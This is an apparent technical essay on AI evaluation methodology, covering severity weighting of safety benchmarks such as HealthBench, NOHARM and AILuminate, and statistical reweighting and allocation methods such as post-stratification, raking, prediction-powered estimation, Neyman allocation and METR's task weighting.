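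Traffic and risk conflict more sharply in safety tests, because some of the worst hazards are rare. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combine the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with the frequency of harmful requests in WildChat. The model refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. Self-harm came up in about 1 in 2,000 WildChat requests and sexual content in about 1 in 17. At those rates, the model would comply with about one self-harm request and 900 sexual ones in every 100,000 requests. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its own formula gives about 900.) A score weighted by traffic would therefore give self-harm very little weight, even though a bad answer can lead to a death. The two hazards would contribute equally to expected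 loss only if a self-harm failure were about 800 times as bad as a sexual-content failure.

Using one severity for a whole category ignores differences in harm among its failures. If A's medical errors were mostly missing advice and B's were mostly wrong doses, a severity of 20 for both would penalize A too heavily relative to B. Grading each failure separately avoids this but takes much more work.

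### Where severities come from

Incident records show what harm past failures caused, but reports are often incomplete and readers interpret them differently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated 10 incidents for the severity of 10 types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Records also leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported, so they are a better guide to how severe a harm is than to how often it happens.

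Researchers can use court records to estimate the harm of a failure in dollars. Yu and colleagues do this for what copyright violations might cost a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. They assume that 1 percent of queries are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, that the model fails on 0.6 percent of those, and that 0.2 percent of failures lead to a lawsuit, which comes to 0.43 lawsuits a year. The expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year if damages are typical, at about $31,600 per lawsuit, and $1.25 million if they are near the top of the range, at about $2.9 million. They offer these figures only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

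Expert panels can also judge harms that have not happened yet. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded bad medical recommendations on a World Health Organization scale with five levels, from no harm to death. These grades only rank harms by severity, so whoever sets the weights still has to decide how many mild harms equal a severe one.

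Licensing exams have long had to combine frequency and severity. The organization that runs an exam usually does a practice analysis, in which it lists the job's tasks and asks practitioners how often they do each one and how critical it is. A panel then uses the answers to set each subject's share of the exam. The US National Council of State Boards of Nursing, for example, asks newly licensed nurses how often they perform each activity and how important it is to patients' safety. A nurse may rarely treat a severe allergic reaction, but the exam should still cover it.

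If the company multiplied frequency by severity, medical advice would get 83 percent of the weight, writing 11 percent, coding 3 percent and mathematics 2 percent. An exam with those proportions would barely test mathematics, which is one reason panels use judgment to adjust the results. An AI evaluator has more freedom, because a category's weight in the score doesn't have to match its share of the questions.

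### How current evaluations handle severity

Most safety tests do not account for how harmful a failure is. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

#### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench accounts for severity when scoring each answer. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed. Physicians wrote criteria for good and bad answers and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 34 that apply to many. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

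The penalty for a dangerous statement depends on how many points the physicians made available for good ones. A −10 criterion removes half of the maximum score in a conversation worth 20 points and a fifth in one worth 50. An answer that earns all 30 points in a conversation but also includes a −10 mistake still scores 67 percent.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official scoring method as a plain average over conversations, so a conversation about a heart attack counts the same as one about a cold. A conversation's score can be negative under this method, but *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises negative scores to zero, so a dangerous answer scores no lower than a useless one.

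The grading criteria can be faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to check the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test. The model flagged 29.6 percent of them for combining several requirements and 65.4 percent as misaligned or too rigid.

#### Clinical tests that grade harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) grades individual recommendations. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors asked specialists, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

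Among 20 recent language models and four specialist clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a vital test. The true share of cases with severe errors may be lower, because the automatic grader often marked a step as missing when the model had implied it.

The main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of models. That stability doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The plain rate of severe errors avoids this problem because it doesn't use these weights.

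A test that looks only for harmful statements would miss most of these errors. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored both harmful statements and harmful omissions in 60 scenarios, including one about a patient who is running out of a sedative and cannot get an appointment. GPT-5.2's statements were less harmful than Claude Opus's (0.09 against 0.16 on a scale up to 3), but its omissions were more harmful (1.13 against 0.79 on a scale up to 4). Some of GPT-5.2's omissions were empty answers, mostly because it had reached the length limit. Claude Opus also graded its own answers, and the choice of grader made a large difference. Of 551 answers that Opus rated as harmful omissions, a second model found no such harm in 87 percent.

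*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) used a panel of language models as graders. The panel flagged 13.4 percent of one model's answers to clinical cases as critical, compared with 2.9 percent of the same model's answers to PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The graders also differed widely, and one gave social harm scores that were twice the panel's average.

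#### Fixed weights for whole categories

Other tests assign severities in advance. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which covers advice on cancer treatment, gives its largest weight, 30 percent, to approving a therapy that the evidence doesn't support. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) measure bias in nine uses of language models. They give a weight of 3 to uses such as medicine and law, 2 to uses such as education, and 1 to news summaries and general chatbots. They acknowledge that choosing these weights involves subjective judgment.

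HALF applies these weights to each dataset, and medicine has two datasets while law has one. Medicine therefore counts twice as much as law, although both are in the most severe group. The number of datasets affects a category's weight, just as the number of questions does in a pooled average.

#### AILuminate

AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. The official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language. The overall grade depends on the percentage of all responses that break the rules, so a response that helps someone build a weapon counts the same as one that defames someone (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

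AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, allows violations in up to 0.1 percent of responses, or 12 of 12,000. All 12 could be about weapons, but AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, which would reveal this. If 1,000 of the prompts were about weapons, 12 violations would be a rate of 1.2 percent, far too high for an Excellent in that category.

The lower grades compare a system with a reference based on two of the safest small open models. A grade of Good means the system produces between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received Good or Very Good. Those grades show that a model is about as safe as the reference or safer, but the reference may not be safe enough for a hazard such as weapons.

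### Alternatives to an average

An evaluator can set a minimum standard for each category and fail any model that misses one. They can also report only the worst category's score, or use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst few percent of outcomes.

For Model A, 8 percent of requests end in a medical failure, so the worst 5 percent of outcomes all have a loss of 20. For Model B, 2 percent of requests end in a medical failure, and other failures make up the remaining 3 percent:

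CVaR for Model B = (2 × 20 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 8.6

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per request | 1.80 | 0.54 | Whether the loss comes from many small harms or a few large ones |
| Minimum standard: 95% in medical advice, 70% elsewhere | Fails on medical advice | Fails on medical advice | How far a model is from the standard |
| Worst category | 60% (medical advice) | 75% (mathematics) | How common and how harmful the failures are |
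| Mean loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | 20 | 8.6 | Everything outside the worst 5% |

The worst-category score draws attention to B's mathematics, although mathematics failures cause less than 5 percent of B's expected loss. The score also tends to be too low when a test has many small categories, because a model will probably do badly on one of them by chance. CVaR depends on the cutoff the evaluator chooses. In the worst 1 percent of outcomes, every failure is medical for both models, so both have a CVaR of 20.

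Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with three language models grading the harm. They argue that averages hide large differences in the worst cases. But in their results, ranking the models by the mean of the worst 5 percent instead of the overall mean swaps only one neighboring pair. CVaR may be more useful as a limit, which they also propose. For instance, five of the 11 models would pass a limit of 4 on their scale.

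Some tests report a minimum standard alongside an average. The rubric in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately so that good marks elsewhere cannot hide them. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tests AI agents on office and business tasks and subtracts a penalty for each type of risk, from 0.2 for work that nobody can audit to 1.0 for deception. A strict pass requires a complete result with no penalties. Of 2,348 complete results, 113 failed this standard only because of a risk. The strict rule treats a poorly documented result like a deceptive one, so the penalties are still useful for telling them apart.

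### Objections to severity weights

People disagree about how bad a harm is, and the evaluator's choice of weights may favor some of them. Yu and colleagues point out that demographic groups can differ systematically in how they rate the same scenario, and see this as useful information about whose values a test reflects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists at academic hospitals.

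Leaving severity out amounts to giving every failure a severity of 1, which hardly anyone believes is right. An evaluator can ask several groups how severe each failure is, including the people it would hurt, and calculate the loss with each group's numbers. Some disagreements won't change which option has the lower loss. For the company, B has the lower loss at any medical severity, even zero. For the software firm, the disagreement matters only if some people put the severity below 3.7.

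A more technical objection is that ratings on an ordered scale aren't quantities, so multiplying them is meaningless. On the seven-point severity scale in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), 1 means almost no harm and 7 includes death. If an evaluator multiplied this rating by a seven-point rating for likelihood, a very unlikely death and a near-certain but almost harmless outcome would both score 7. IatroBench multiplies omission scores by weights for urgency, so sending someone in an emergency to help they have said they can't reach (3 × 4) scores the same as completely refusing to engage with a typical medication question (4 × 3). Gringras found that three main results held with or without the weights. That offers some reassurance about those results, but it doesn't make the products meaningful.

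An evaluator can set the weights by asking a panel directly for ratios, such as how many mild errors it would accept to prevent one severe error. For a test about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues had experts convert four levels of need into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Experts may find these questions hard, and an evaluator who doubts the answers can instead report the failure rate at each level of harm.

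Even with proper ratios, one catastrophic category can dominate the total loss. Suppose that 1 request in 10 million is for help with a biological weapon and that the company assigns a failure there a severity of 100 million. The loss from this category is then 10 times its failure rate. After 50 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, for a loss of 0.58. That is more than B's loss from everything else, so the total would depend mostly on a failure rate the company hasn't measured.

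In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs for the same statistical analysis, and 17 of them ran. Eight did about as well as middling human entries in an earlier competition, while two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The average error of the 17 was about 19 billion, which is not representative of any of them. The size of an error is also a poor measure of its harm, because an analyst would probably notice an absurd result but might act on a plausible wrong one.

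Any average lets good results in one category offset dangerous failures in another. If Model A's writing became perfect, its traffic-weighted score would rise by 16.5 points, more than the 12 points it would lose by getting every medical question wrong. With a medical severity of 20, perfect writing would offset a rise of only about 4 points in the medical failure rate. Severity weights greatly reduce this offsetting but still allow it, whereas a minimum standard for medical advice prevents it.

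### Choosing between an average and a minimum standard

An average suits decisions where less total harm is simply better. A developer can use expected loss to decide which faults to fix first, and a buyer can use it to choose among models that are all safe enough. A public health agency may care more about total harm than harm per request. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm to US teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time, and most of the difference comes from ChatGPT's far larger share of users. The agency can use the total to decide where to act first, but a school choosing between the two models should compare how each one answers.

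A minimum standard is better for deciding whether to release a system or let it do something new, especially if a failure could be irreversible or would hurt people who get no benefit from the system. It also suits catastrophic hazards, because the evaluator can limit the failure rate without quantifying the harm a catastrophe would cause. The evaluator can apply the minimum standards first and then rank the models that pass by expected loss.

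The standard should account for what would happen without the system. A rule against any severe error would have excluded every system that Wu and colleagues tested. Yet doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of their cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. This shows that withholding advice can also do harm, although doing nothing is a weak comparison because most patients would eventually see a doctor.

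Under the 95 percent standard, the company can't release either model for medical advice. It could launch Model B with medical advice switched off, which would remove 0.40 of the model's expected loss of 0.54 per request. But medical requests are a fifth of the traffic, so if refusing one did an average harm of 2, a tenth of the harm of a medical error, the refusals would add 0.40 back.

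## Reweighting an old test and allocating questions in a new one

Once the company has chosen its weights, from traffic shares or from severities, it can apply them to the answers it already has or write a new test with better proportions. Reweighting doesn't require writing new questions or running the models again. But the new score is usually less precise than the old one, and any faults in the old questions still affect it.

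### Post-stratification

Post-stratification recomputes a score with each category weighted by its share of the target population instead of its share of the test. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer a survey, by counting each young person's answers more heavily. As in importance sampling, a question's weight is its category's share of traffic divided by that category's share of the test.

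| Category | Questions | Share of test | Share of traffic | Weight of each question | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 50% | 15% | 0.30 | 150 |
| Mathematics | 300 | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 100 |
| Writing | 150 | 15% | 55% | 3.67 | 550 |
| Medical advice | 50 | 5% | 20% | 4.00 | 200 |

Model A's traffic-weighted score is 72 percent, which is the total weight of the questions it got right divided by 1,000. With these weights, one medical answer counts as much as 13 coding answers.

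Three quarters of the score depends on only 200 questions, so chance has more influence on it. Write *w* for a question's weight and *v* for the variance of a single result. If the results are independent and equally variable, the variance of the weighted average is *v* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)², while the variance of a plain average of *n* questions is *v* / *n*. The two are equal when *n* is:

Effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

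For the company, this is 1,000² / 2,895, or about 345, so the reweighted test is about as precise as a test of 345 questions in the right proportions. Model A's standard error rises from about 1.2 points to 2.5. Model B's lead of 12.25 points is still clear, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points even if the two models' errors are unrelated.

The loss of precision depends on the target. For the software firm, where 80 percent of requests are about coding, the same 1,000 questions have an effective sample size of about 708.

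Reweighting doesn't always change the order of the models. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) rescored 15 models on MMLU using three weightings: equal weight for each of its 57 subjects, equal weight for each question, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order under all three, although their scores changed.

The categories can be levels of difficulty instead of subjects. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in many writing styles and discarded any version that had lost information needed for the answer. This left a different subset of the questions in each style, and some subsets could have been easier than others. They therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well models did on them, and used post-stratification to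 restore the original mix of difficulty.

### Weights for individual questions

If a test has no useful categories, an evaluator can estimate a weight for each question from its text. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. Its program estimates how common each kind of prompt is in both benchmarks, then weights each old question by the frequency of its kind of prompt in the new benchmark divided by the frequency in the old one.

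The predicted code correctness scores were off by an average of 1.1 percent. But all four models in the study belong to the CodeLlama family, so the method may be less accurate for other models or outside programming.

Some questions can get very large weights, so a few of them could determine the whole score. Shi and colleagues limit this by clipping the weights, which means reducing any weight above a maximum to that maximum. Clipping makes the score more stable but moves it away from the target. If the company capped its weights at 2, Model A's standard error would fall only from 2.5 to 2.1 points, while its score would rise from 72 to 74.6, bringing back a quarter of the original error.

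### Raking

Post-stratification requires the share of every category. An evaluator sometimes knows only the shares for two separate features, such as the share of requests on each subject and the share that are short. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of shares, then the other, and repeats until the weights match both.

Suppose the company knows that 20 percent of requests are medical and 70 percent are short messages typed on phones. It doesn't know how many are both.

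| | Short, in the test | Long, in the test | Short, after raking | Long, after raking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Other | 290 | 660 | 580 | 220 |

The company first multiplies the medical row by 4 and the other row by 0.84. This corrects the subject shares, but short questions make up only 28 percent of the total. It then multiplies the short column by 2.46 and the long column by 0.42. This corrects the length shares but lowers the medical share to 17 percent, so the company adjusts the rows again. After a few rounds, both sets of shares are correct, and each short medical question has a weight of 12.

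Raking keeps the test's relationship between subject and length. In this test, medical questions are less likely than others to be short. If medical questions in real use tend to be short, the raked weights will be wrong even though the totals for subject and length are both right.

The totals alone don't rule out that every medical message is long, or that every one is short. Suppose Model A answers 40 percent of the short medical questions correctly and 65 percent of the long ones. Raking estimates its medical accuracy at 50 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, recommends calculating this kind of range for opinion estimates when the census gives only separate totals. In two well-known examples from political science, the ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

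### What weights cannot mend

Reweighting can't make up for a category that has no questions. Suppose the assistant can now open files, and 5 percent of requests ask it to edit contracts. The test has no questions on contracts, so there are no results to reweight. If the other requests keep their relative shares, Model A's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68.4 percent, if it fails every contract request, to 73.4 percent, if it passes them all. Ignoring the missing category amounts to assuming that the model does as well on contracts as on everything else. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* likewise defines deployment-weighted scores only when the benchmark includes every kind of request that occurs in deployment.

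Weights also can't correct for questions that are unlike the real requests in their category. The company's medical questions might be textbook cases, while a real user might write only that their chest has felt strange since last night and ask if they should worry.

If Model A's accuracy on such messages is 40 percent instead of 60, the traffic-weighted score is 4 points too high. The same mistake adds only 1 point to the pooled score, where medical advice has a weight of 5 percent. Reweighting quadruples this error because it gives the faulty questions more weight.

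The experiment by Truong and colleagues suggests that wording alone can matter this much. They had a model rewrite questions in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people with different jobs, ages, native languages and levels of education. They then tested ten models on questions about conversations, common sense and data science code. To separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting, they compared the results with those for versions rewritten in standard American English. Most of the styles lowered performance, and some did so for nearly every model.

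The personas are a language model's imitation of how people write, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that they match real users. Rewriting is an easy way to find out if a model is sensitive to style. The company needs a sample of its users' actual messages to measure how well the model performs for them.

### Borrowing strength for thin categories

When a category has only a few questions, an evaluator can improve its estimate by using results from similar categories. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a way to do this called multilevel regression with post-stratification. A regression first estimates the result in each cell, meaning each combination of features such as subject and length, using data from other cells to help estimate those with few questions. The evaluator then averages these estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

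The method comes from survey research. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyzes a classic example of it, which used census data and many polls to estimate support for same-sex marriage in individual US states.

As when correcting a capability profile for chance, noisier scores move further, but here they move toward the regression's prediction instead of the overall average. Write *U* for the variance that comes from having few questions and *R* for the variance of real differences between categories that the regression can't predict. Then:

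Estimate = [*R* / (*R* + *U*)] × observed score + [*U* / (*R* + *U*)] × predicted score

Suppose ten of the medical questions concern drug interactions and Model A gets four right. Its observed score is 40 percent, with a variance of 240 squared points. The regression predicts 60 percent, and real scores typically differ from its predictions by 10 points, for a variance of 100. The observed score therefore gets a weight of 100/340, or 0.29, and the prediction gets the remaining 0.71, which gives an estimate of 54 percent.

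This estimate is reasonable for a typical topic, but it could hide a real weakness. If Model A's true accuracy on drug interaction questions is only 40 percent, the regression has hidden most of the problem. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw result and the number of questions next to the estimate, and write more questions on topics where poor performance would be dangerous.

### Combining a few human grades with many machine grades

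Often the company has plenty of real requests but can't afford to have clinicians grade the answers. Prediction-powered estimation uses a language model to grade all the answers, then uses a few human grades to correct its errors:

Estimate = average machine grade on all answers + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the answers that people also graded

Suppose a judge model accepts 62 percent of Model A's answers to 2,000 real medical requests. Clinicians grade a random 50 of those answers and accept 60 percent, while the judge accepts 66 percent of the same 50. The judge is 6 points too lenient on this sample, so we subtract 6 from 62 and estimate that clinicians would accept 56 percent of all the answers. This is lower than the clinicians' 60 percent because the judge accepted 66 percent of the sample but only 62 percent of the full set, which suggests the sampled answers were better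 than average.

The correction also adds noise. If human and machine grades have the same variance and *r* is the correlation between them, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − *r*) times the variance of a human grade. With very many machine grades, the method is therefore more precise than using the human grades alone only when *r* is above 0.5.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 categories. They had the results of Microsoft's phi-4 model on every question but used only a tenth of them, about 27 per category, to estimate its accuracy in each category. They predicted the other results from the answers of an earlier model specialized in mathematics (correlation with phi-4's results 0.31), the answers of a small general model (0.33), or the share of past models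 that got each question right (0.61). The table gives the typical error of the category estimates in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics model as predictor | Small general model as predictor | Past difficulty as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known results only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Plain prediction-powered estimate | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, with a tuned correction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
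| Tuned, and borrowing from related categories | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With the weak predictors, the plain method was worse than ignoring the predictions. Tuning fixes this by shrinking the correction when the predictions are poor. The best combination cut the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points, about as much as the company would gain by doubling the number of human grades. Borrowing strength added little when the regression had no useful information about the categories. The largest gains generally came from giving the regression the average prediction for each category.

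Kawano and colleagues also used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated each response from 1 to 100. They divided 68,371 ratings into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. Their best method used a judge model's grades and features of the conversations, such as response length, and reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the groups with the fewest ratings, the average 95 percent interval narrowed from 15 points to 7. The method helped these groups most, and an evaluator would most want to examine them because they also had the lowest satisfaction.

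The best version of the method differed between the two datasets, so Kawano and colleagues recommend checking the versions on held-out grades before choosing one.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* gives a formula for how much cheap grades can help. Write π for the share of answers that have reliable grades and *R*² for the share of the variation in those grades that the cheap signals explain:

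Gain = 1 / [1 − (1 − π) × *R*²]

If people grade a tenth of the answers and the cheap signals explain half the variation, the gain is about 1.8, so 100 human grades give as precise an estimate as about 180 would without the signals. The paper reports gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight public benchmarks. By its formula, an 11-fold gain requires the cheap signals to explain more than 90 percent of the variation, which is probably more realistic for school mathematics than for medical advice.

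A different approach is to estimate the judge's error rates directly and correct for them. Suppose a judge detects 80 percent of bad medical answers, wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones, and flags 38 percent overall. The true failure rate is then (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 40 percent.

With few human grades, the judge's error rates are uncertain, and this calculation can go badly wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human grades to set a plausible range for each rate and keeps the estimate within those ranges. This reduced the squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that use one pair of error rates for the whole test. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative, and its gains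 were largest when human grades were scarcest. The method reduces noise by introducing some bias, so it could make the estimate worse if the ranges are wrong.

### Matching benchmark questions to real queries

*MixEval* (2024) collected real queries from the web and matched them with similar questions from existing benchmarks. The mix of queries therefore determines the mix of questions, and each question still has a known answer. Collecting new queries or adding benchmarks to the pool can refresh the test.

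The result depends on whose queries are collected and which questions are available to match them. Almost a third of MixEval's questions come from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and another fifth from MMLU. Web queries also differ from requests to an assistant, which may explain why humanities and social science make up more than twice as large a share of MixEval as of Chatbot Arena. Matching changes the mix of questions, but they are still exam questions, so the company's medical questions would still read like a textbook.

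*MixEval-X* (2024) extended the method to images and other media. For questions about images, its ranking of models correlated 98.1 and 96.3 percent with two leaderboards based on users' votes. This is good evidence that it ranks models well overall, but weaker evidence that each category has the right share of questions.

Later work has moved toward writing new questions for each use. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) has language models write a test from a description of the task, answer it and grade each other's answers. It guarantees a minimum number of questions for every combination of listed features, such as topic and difficulty, and reports how many it wrote for each. Across four specialized subjects, three different models came first, so a single general ranking would have misled most buyers.

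CoEval does not need traffic data, which is convenient for a new product. But it can only cover features that somebody lists, and equal minimums do not make a test match real use. Tests that models write also warrant some caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR recently had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, though that task was harder than writing questions to a plan.

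### How many questions each category needs

A company that writes a new test can choose the number of questions in each category. If *d* is a category's weight, σ is the standard deviation of its results and *n* is its number of questions, the variance of the overall score is:

Variance = Σ *d*² × σ² / *n*

Adding one question to a category reduces the score's variance by about *d*² × σ² / *n*². In the best split, this reduction is the same for every category, because otherwise the company could lower the variance further by moving a question from one category to another. The reductions are equal when *n* is proportional to *d* × σ, a rule statisticians call Neyman allocation.

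For results that are either right or wrong, σ is √[*a* × (1 − *a*)], where *a* is the model's accuracy. It is largest at 50 percent accuracy and zero at 100 percent, so a model that is always right needs no further checking. With Model A's accuracies and the traffic weights, 1,000 questions split into about 103 for coding, 92 for mathematics, 579 for writing and 225 for medical advice.

If the company multiplies the weights by its severities, with a medical failure 20 times as bad as any other, the split of questions becomes 20, 17, 110 and 853. The last two columns below show how precisely each test would measure Model A's traffic-weighted accuracy and its expected loss of 1.80 per request.

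| Test | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Medical advice | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, reweighted | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 | 2.5 points | 0.28 |
| Traffic proportions | 150 | 100 | 550 | 200 | 1.4 points | 0.14 |
| Neyman, traffic weights | 103 | 92 | 579 | 225 | 1.4 points | 0.13 |
| Neyman, with severities | 20 | 17 | 110 | 853 | 2.8 points | 0.07 |
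| Compromise | 100 | 100 | 350 | 450 | 1.5 points | 0.09 |

For estimating traffic-weighted accuracy, allocating questions in proportion to traffic is almost as good as the Neyman rule, because the standard deviation of a question's score varies much less between categories than the traffic shares do. It is 0.3 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.49 at 60 percent. The company would need more than 3,200 questions in the old proportions to get the same precision.

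The gains are also modest in practice. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) had a cheaper model answer each question several times and used the variation in meaning among its answers to guess where results would be uncertain. Sampling equally from groups of questions, or in proportion to group size, gave about 91 percent of the squared error of simple random sampling. An approximate Neyman rule reduced this to about 84 percent.

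The rule can't be applied exactly because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes, nobody knows the standard deviations until they have graded the answers. The usual solution is to estimate them with a pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests a version for deciding how often to repeat each question: run every question a few times, estimate how much its results vary, and allocate the remaining runs accordingly.

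A small pilot can misjudge how much results vary within a category. If a model's accuracy in a category is 95 percent, it has a 60 percent chance of answering all ten pilot questions correctly. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule assigns no further questions. *TS-Neyman* (2026) also warns of the opposite error, where a few chance failures make a category look more variable than it is and it receives too many questions. Its method accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates when choosing where to sample next. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites it for showing that simpler rules can fail severely after small pilots.

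### Minimum numbers, stress sets and random selection

The severity-weighted split would measure expected loss well but nearly everything else poorly. With only 17 mathematics questions, the margin of error for mathematics accuracy would be about 19 points either way. Traffic-weighted accuracy would be less precise than on the old test. The company might also revise the severities, and a test this lopsided would then be hard to reuse.

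A minimum number of questions per category avoids most of these problems. The compromise in the table has at least 100 questions in every category, which keeps each category's margin within about 10 points, and it measures both accuracy and loss nearly as well as the test designed for each. It also has the 299 or more medical questions the company would need to rule out a dangerous failure that happens once in 100 medical requests. The minimum also protects against basing the split on the wrong model's accuracies. Model B's accuracies, for example, would give a traffic-weighted split of 167, 120, 546 and 167.

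Questions about suspected faults belong in a separate stress set. For example, the company could collect 300 messages that mention two medicines because it knows its assistant sometimes handles such messages badly. If it added them to the main medical category, they would make up 40 percent of that category instead of their real share, and the medical score would be too low. The company can report the stress set separately or use importance sampling to weight the results by how often such messages occur in real use.

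Within a category, the company should choose questions at random from real requests, or at least from a list that somebody made without knowing the models' answers. Staff tend to prefer requests that led to a complaint or look interesting. Kawano and colleagues simulated this bias with PRISM by sampling user-rejected responses about twice as often as the others. The estimated satisfaction was too low, and collecting more grades did not help. A larger sample had the same bias but a smaller margin of error, so the margins missed the true value far more often than they should have. Prediction-powered estimation doesn't fix this either, since the judge's errors on the chosen responses may differ from its errors on the rest.

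Random selection is also hard to beat for shortening a test. Several methods pick a small set of questions that predicted older models' full scores well. Kawano and colleagues cite research in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the older ones.

### Limiting families of similar tasks

If 100 of the 450 medical questions are versions of one case, a single quirk of the model could change the score by many points.

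METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did.

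The square root is a compromise between treating similar tasks as independent and treating them as copies. For a family of 16, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 between results, because the design effect is then 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 and the 16 tasks give as much information as 4 independent ones. For smaller families, it implies a higher correlation.

METR found that removing the weighting changed the time horizons by less than 10 percent. The choice of tasks matters far more, and often leaves the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the set, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from the model's success on a group of only five tasks.

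It is therefore better to limit family size when writing a test than to down-weight large families later, because down-weighting reduces a family's influence but can't add the variety the test lacks. In a separate post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring performance at 99 percent reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. With less varied tasks, the test could miss a type of task that an agent would fail in real use.

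### Adding new questions without losing the trend

A test needs new questions as users find new uses for a system and incidents reveal new faults. But every change to the questions makes it harder to tell whether a different score comes from the model or from the test.

METR ran into this problem when it updated its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR ran 14 of the 33 models it had tested earlier on the new set. The time horizon estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. For models released since 2023, the time horizon now appeared to double every 131 days instead of every 165.

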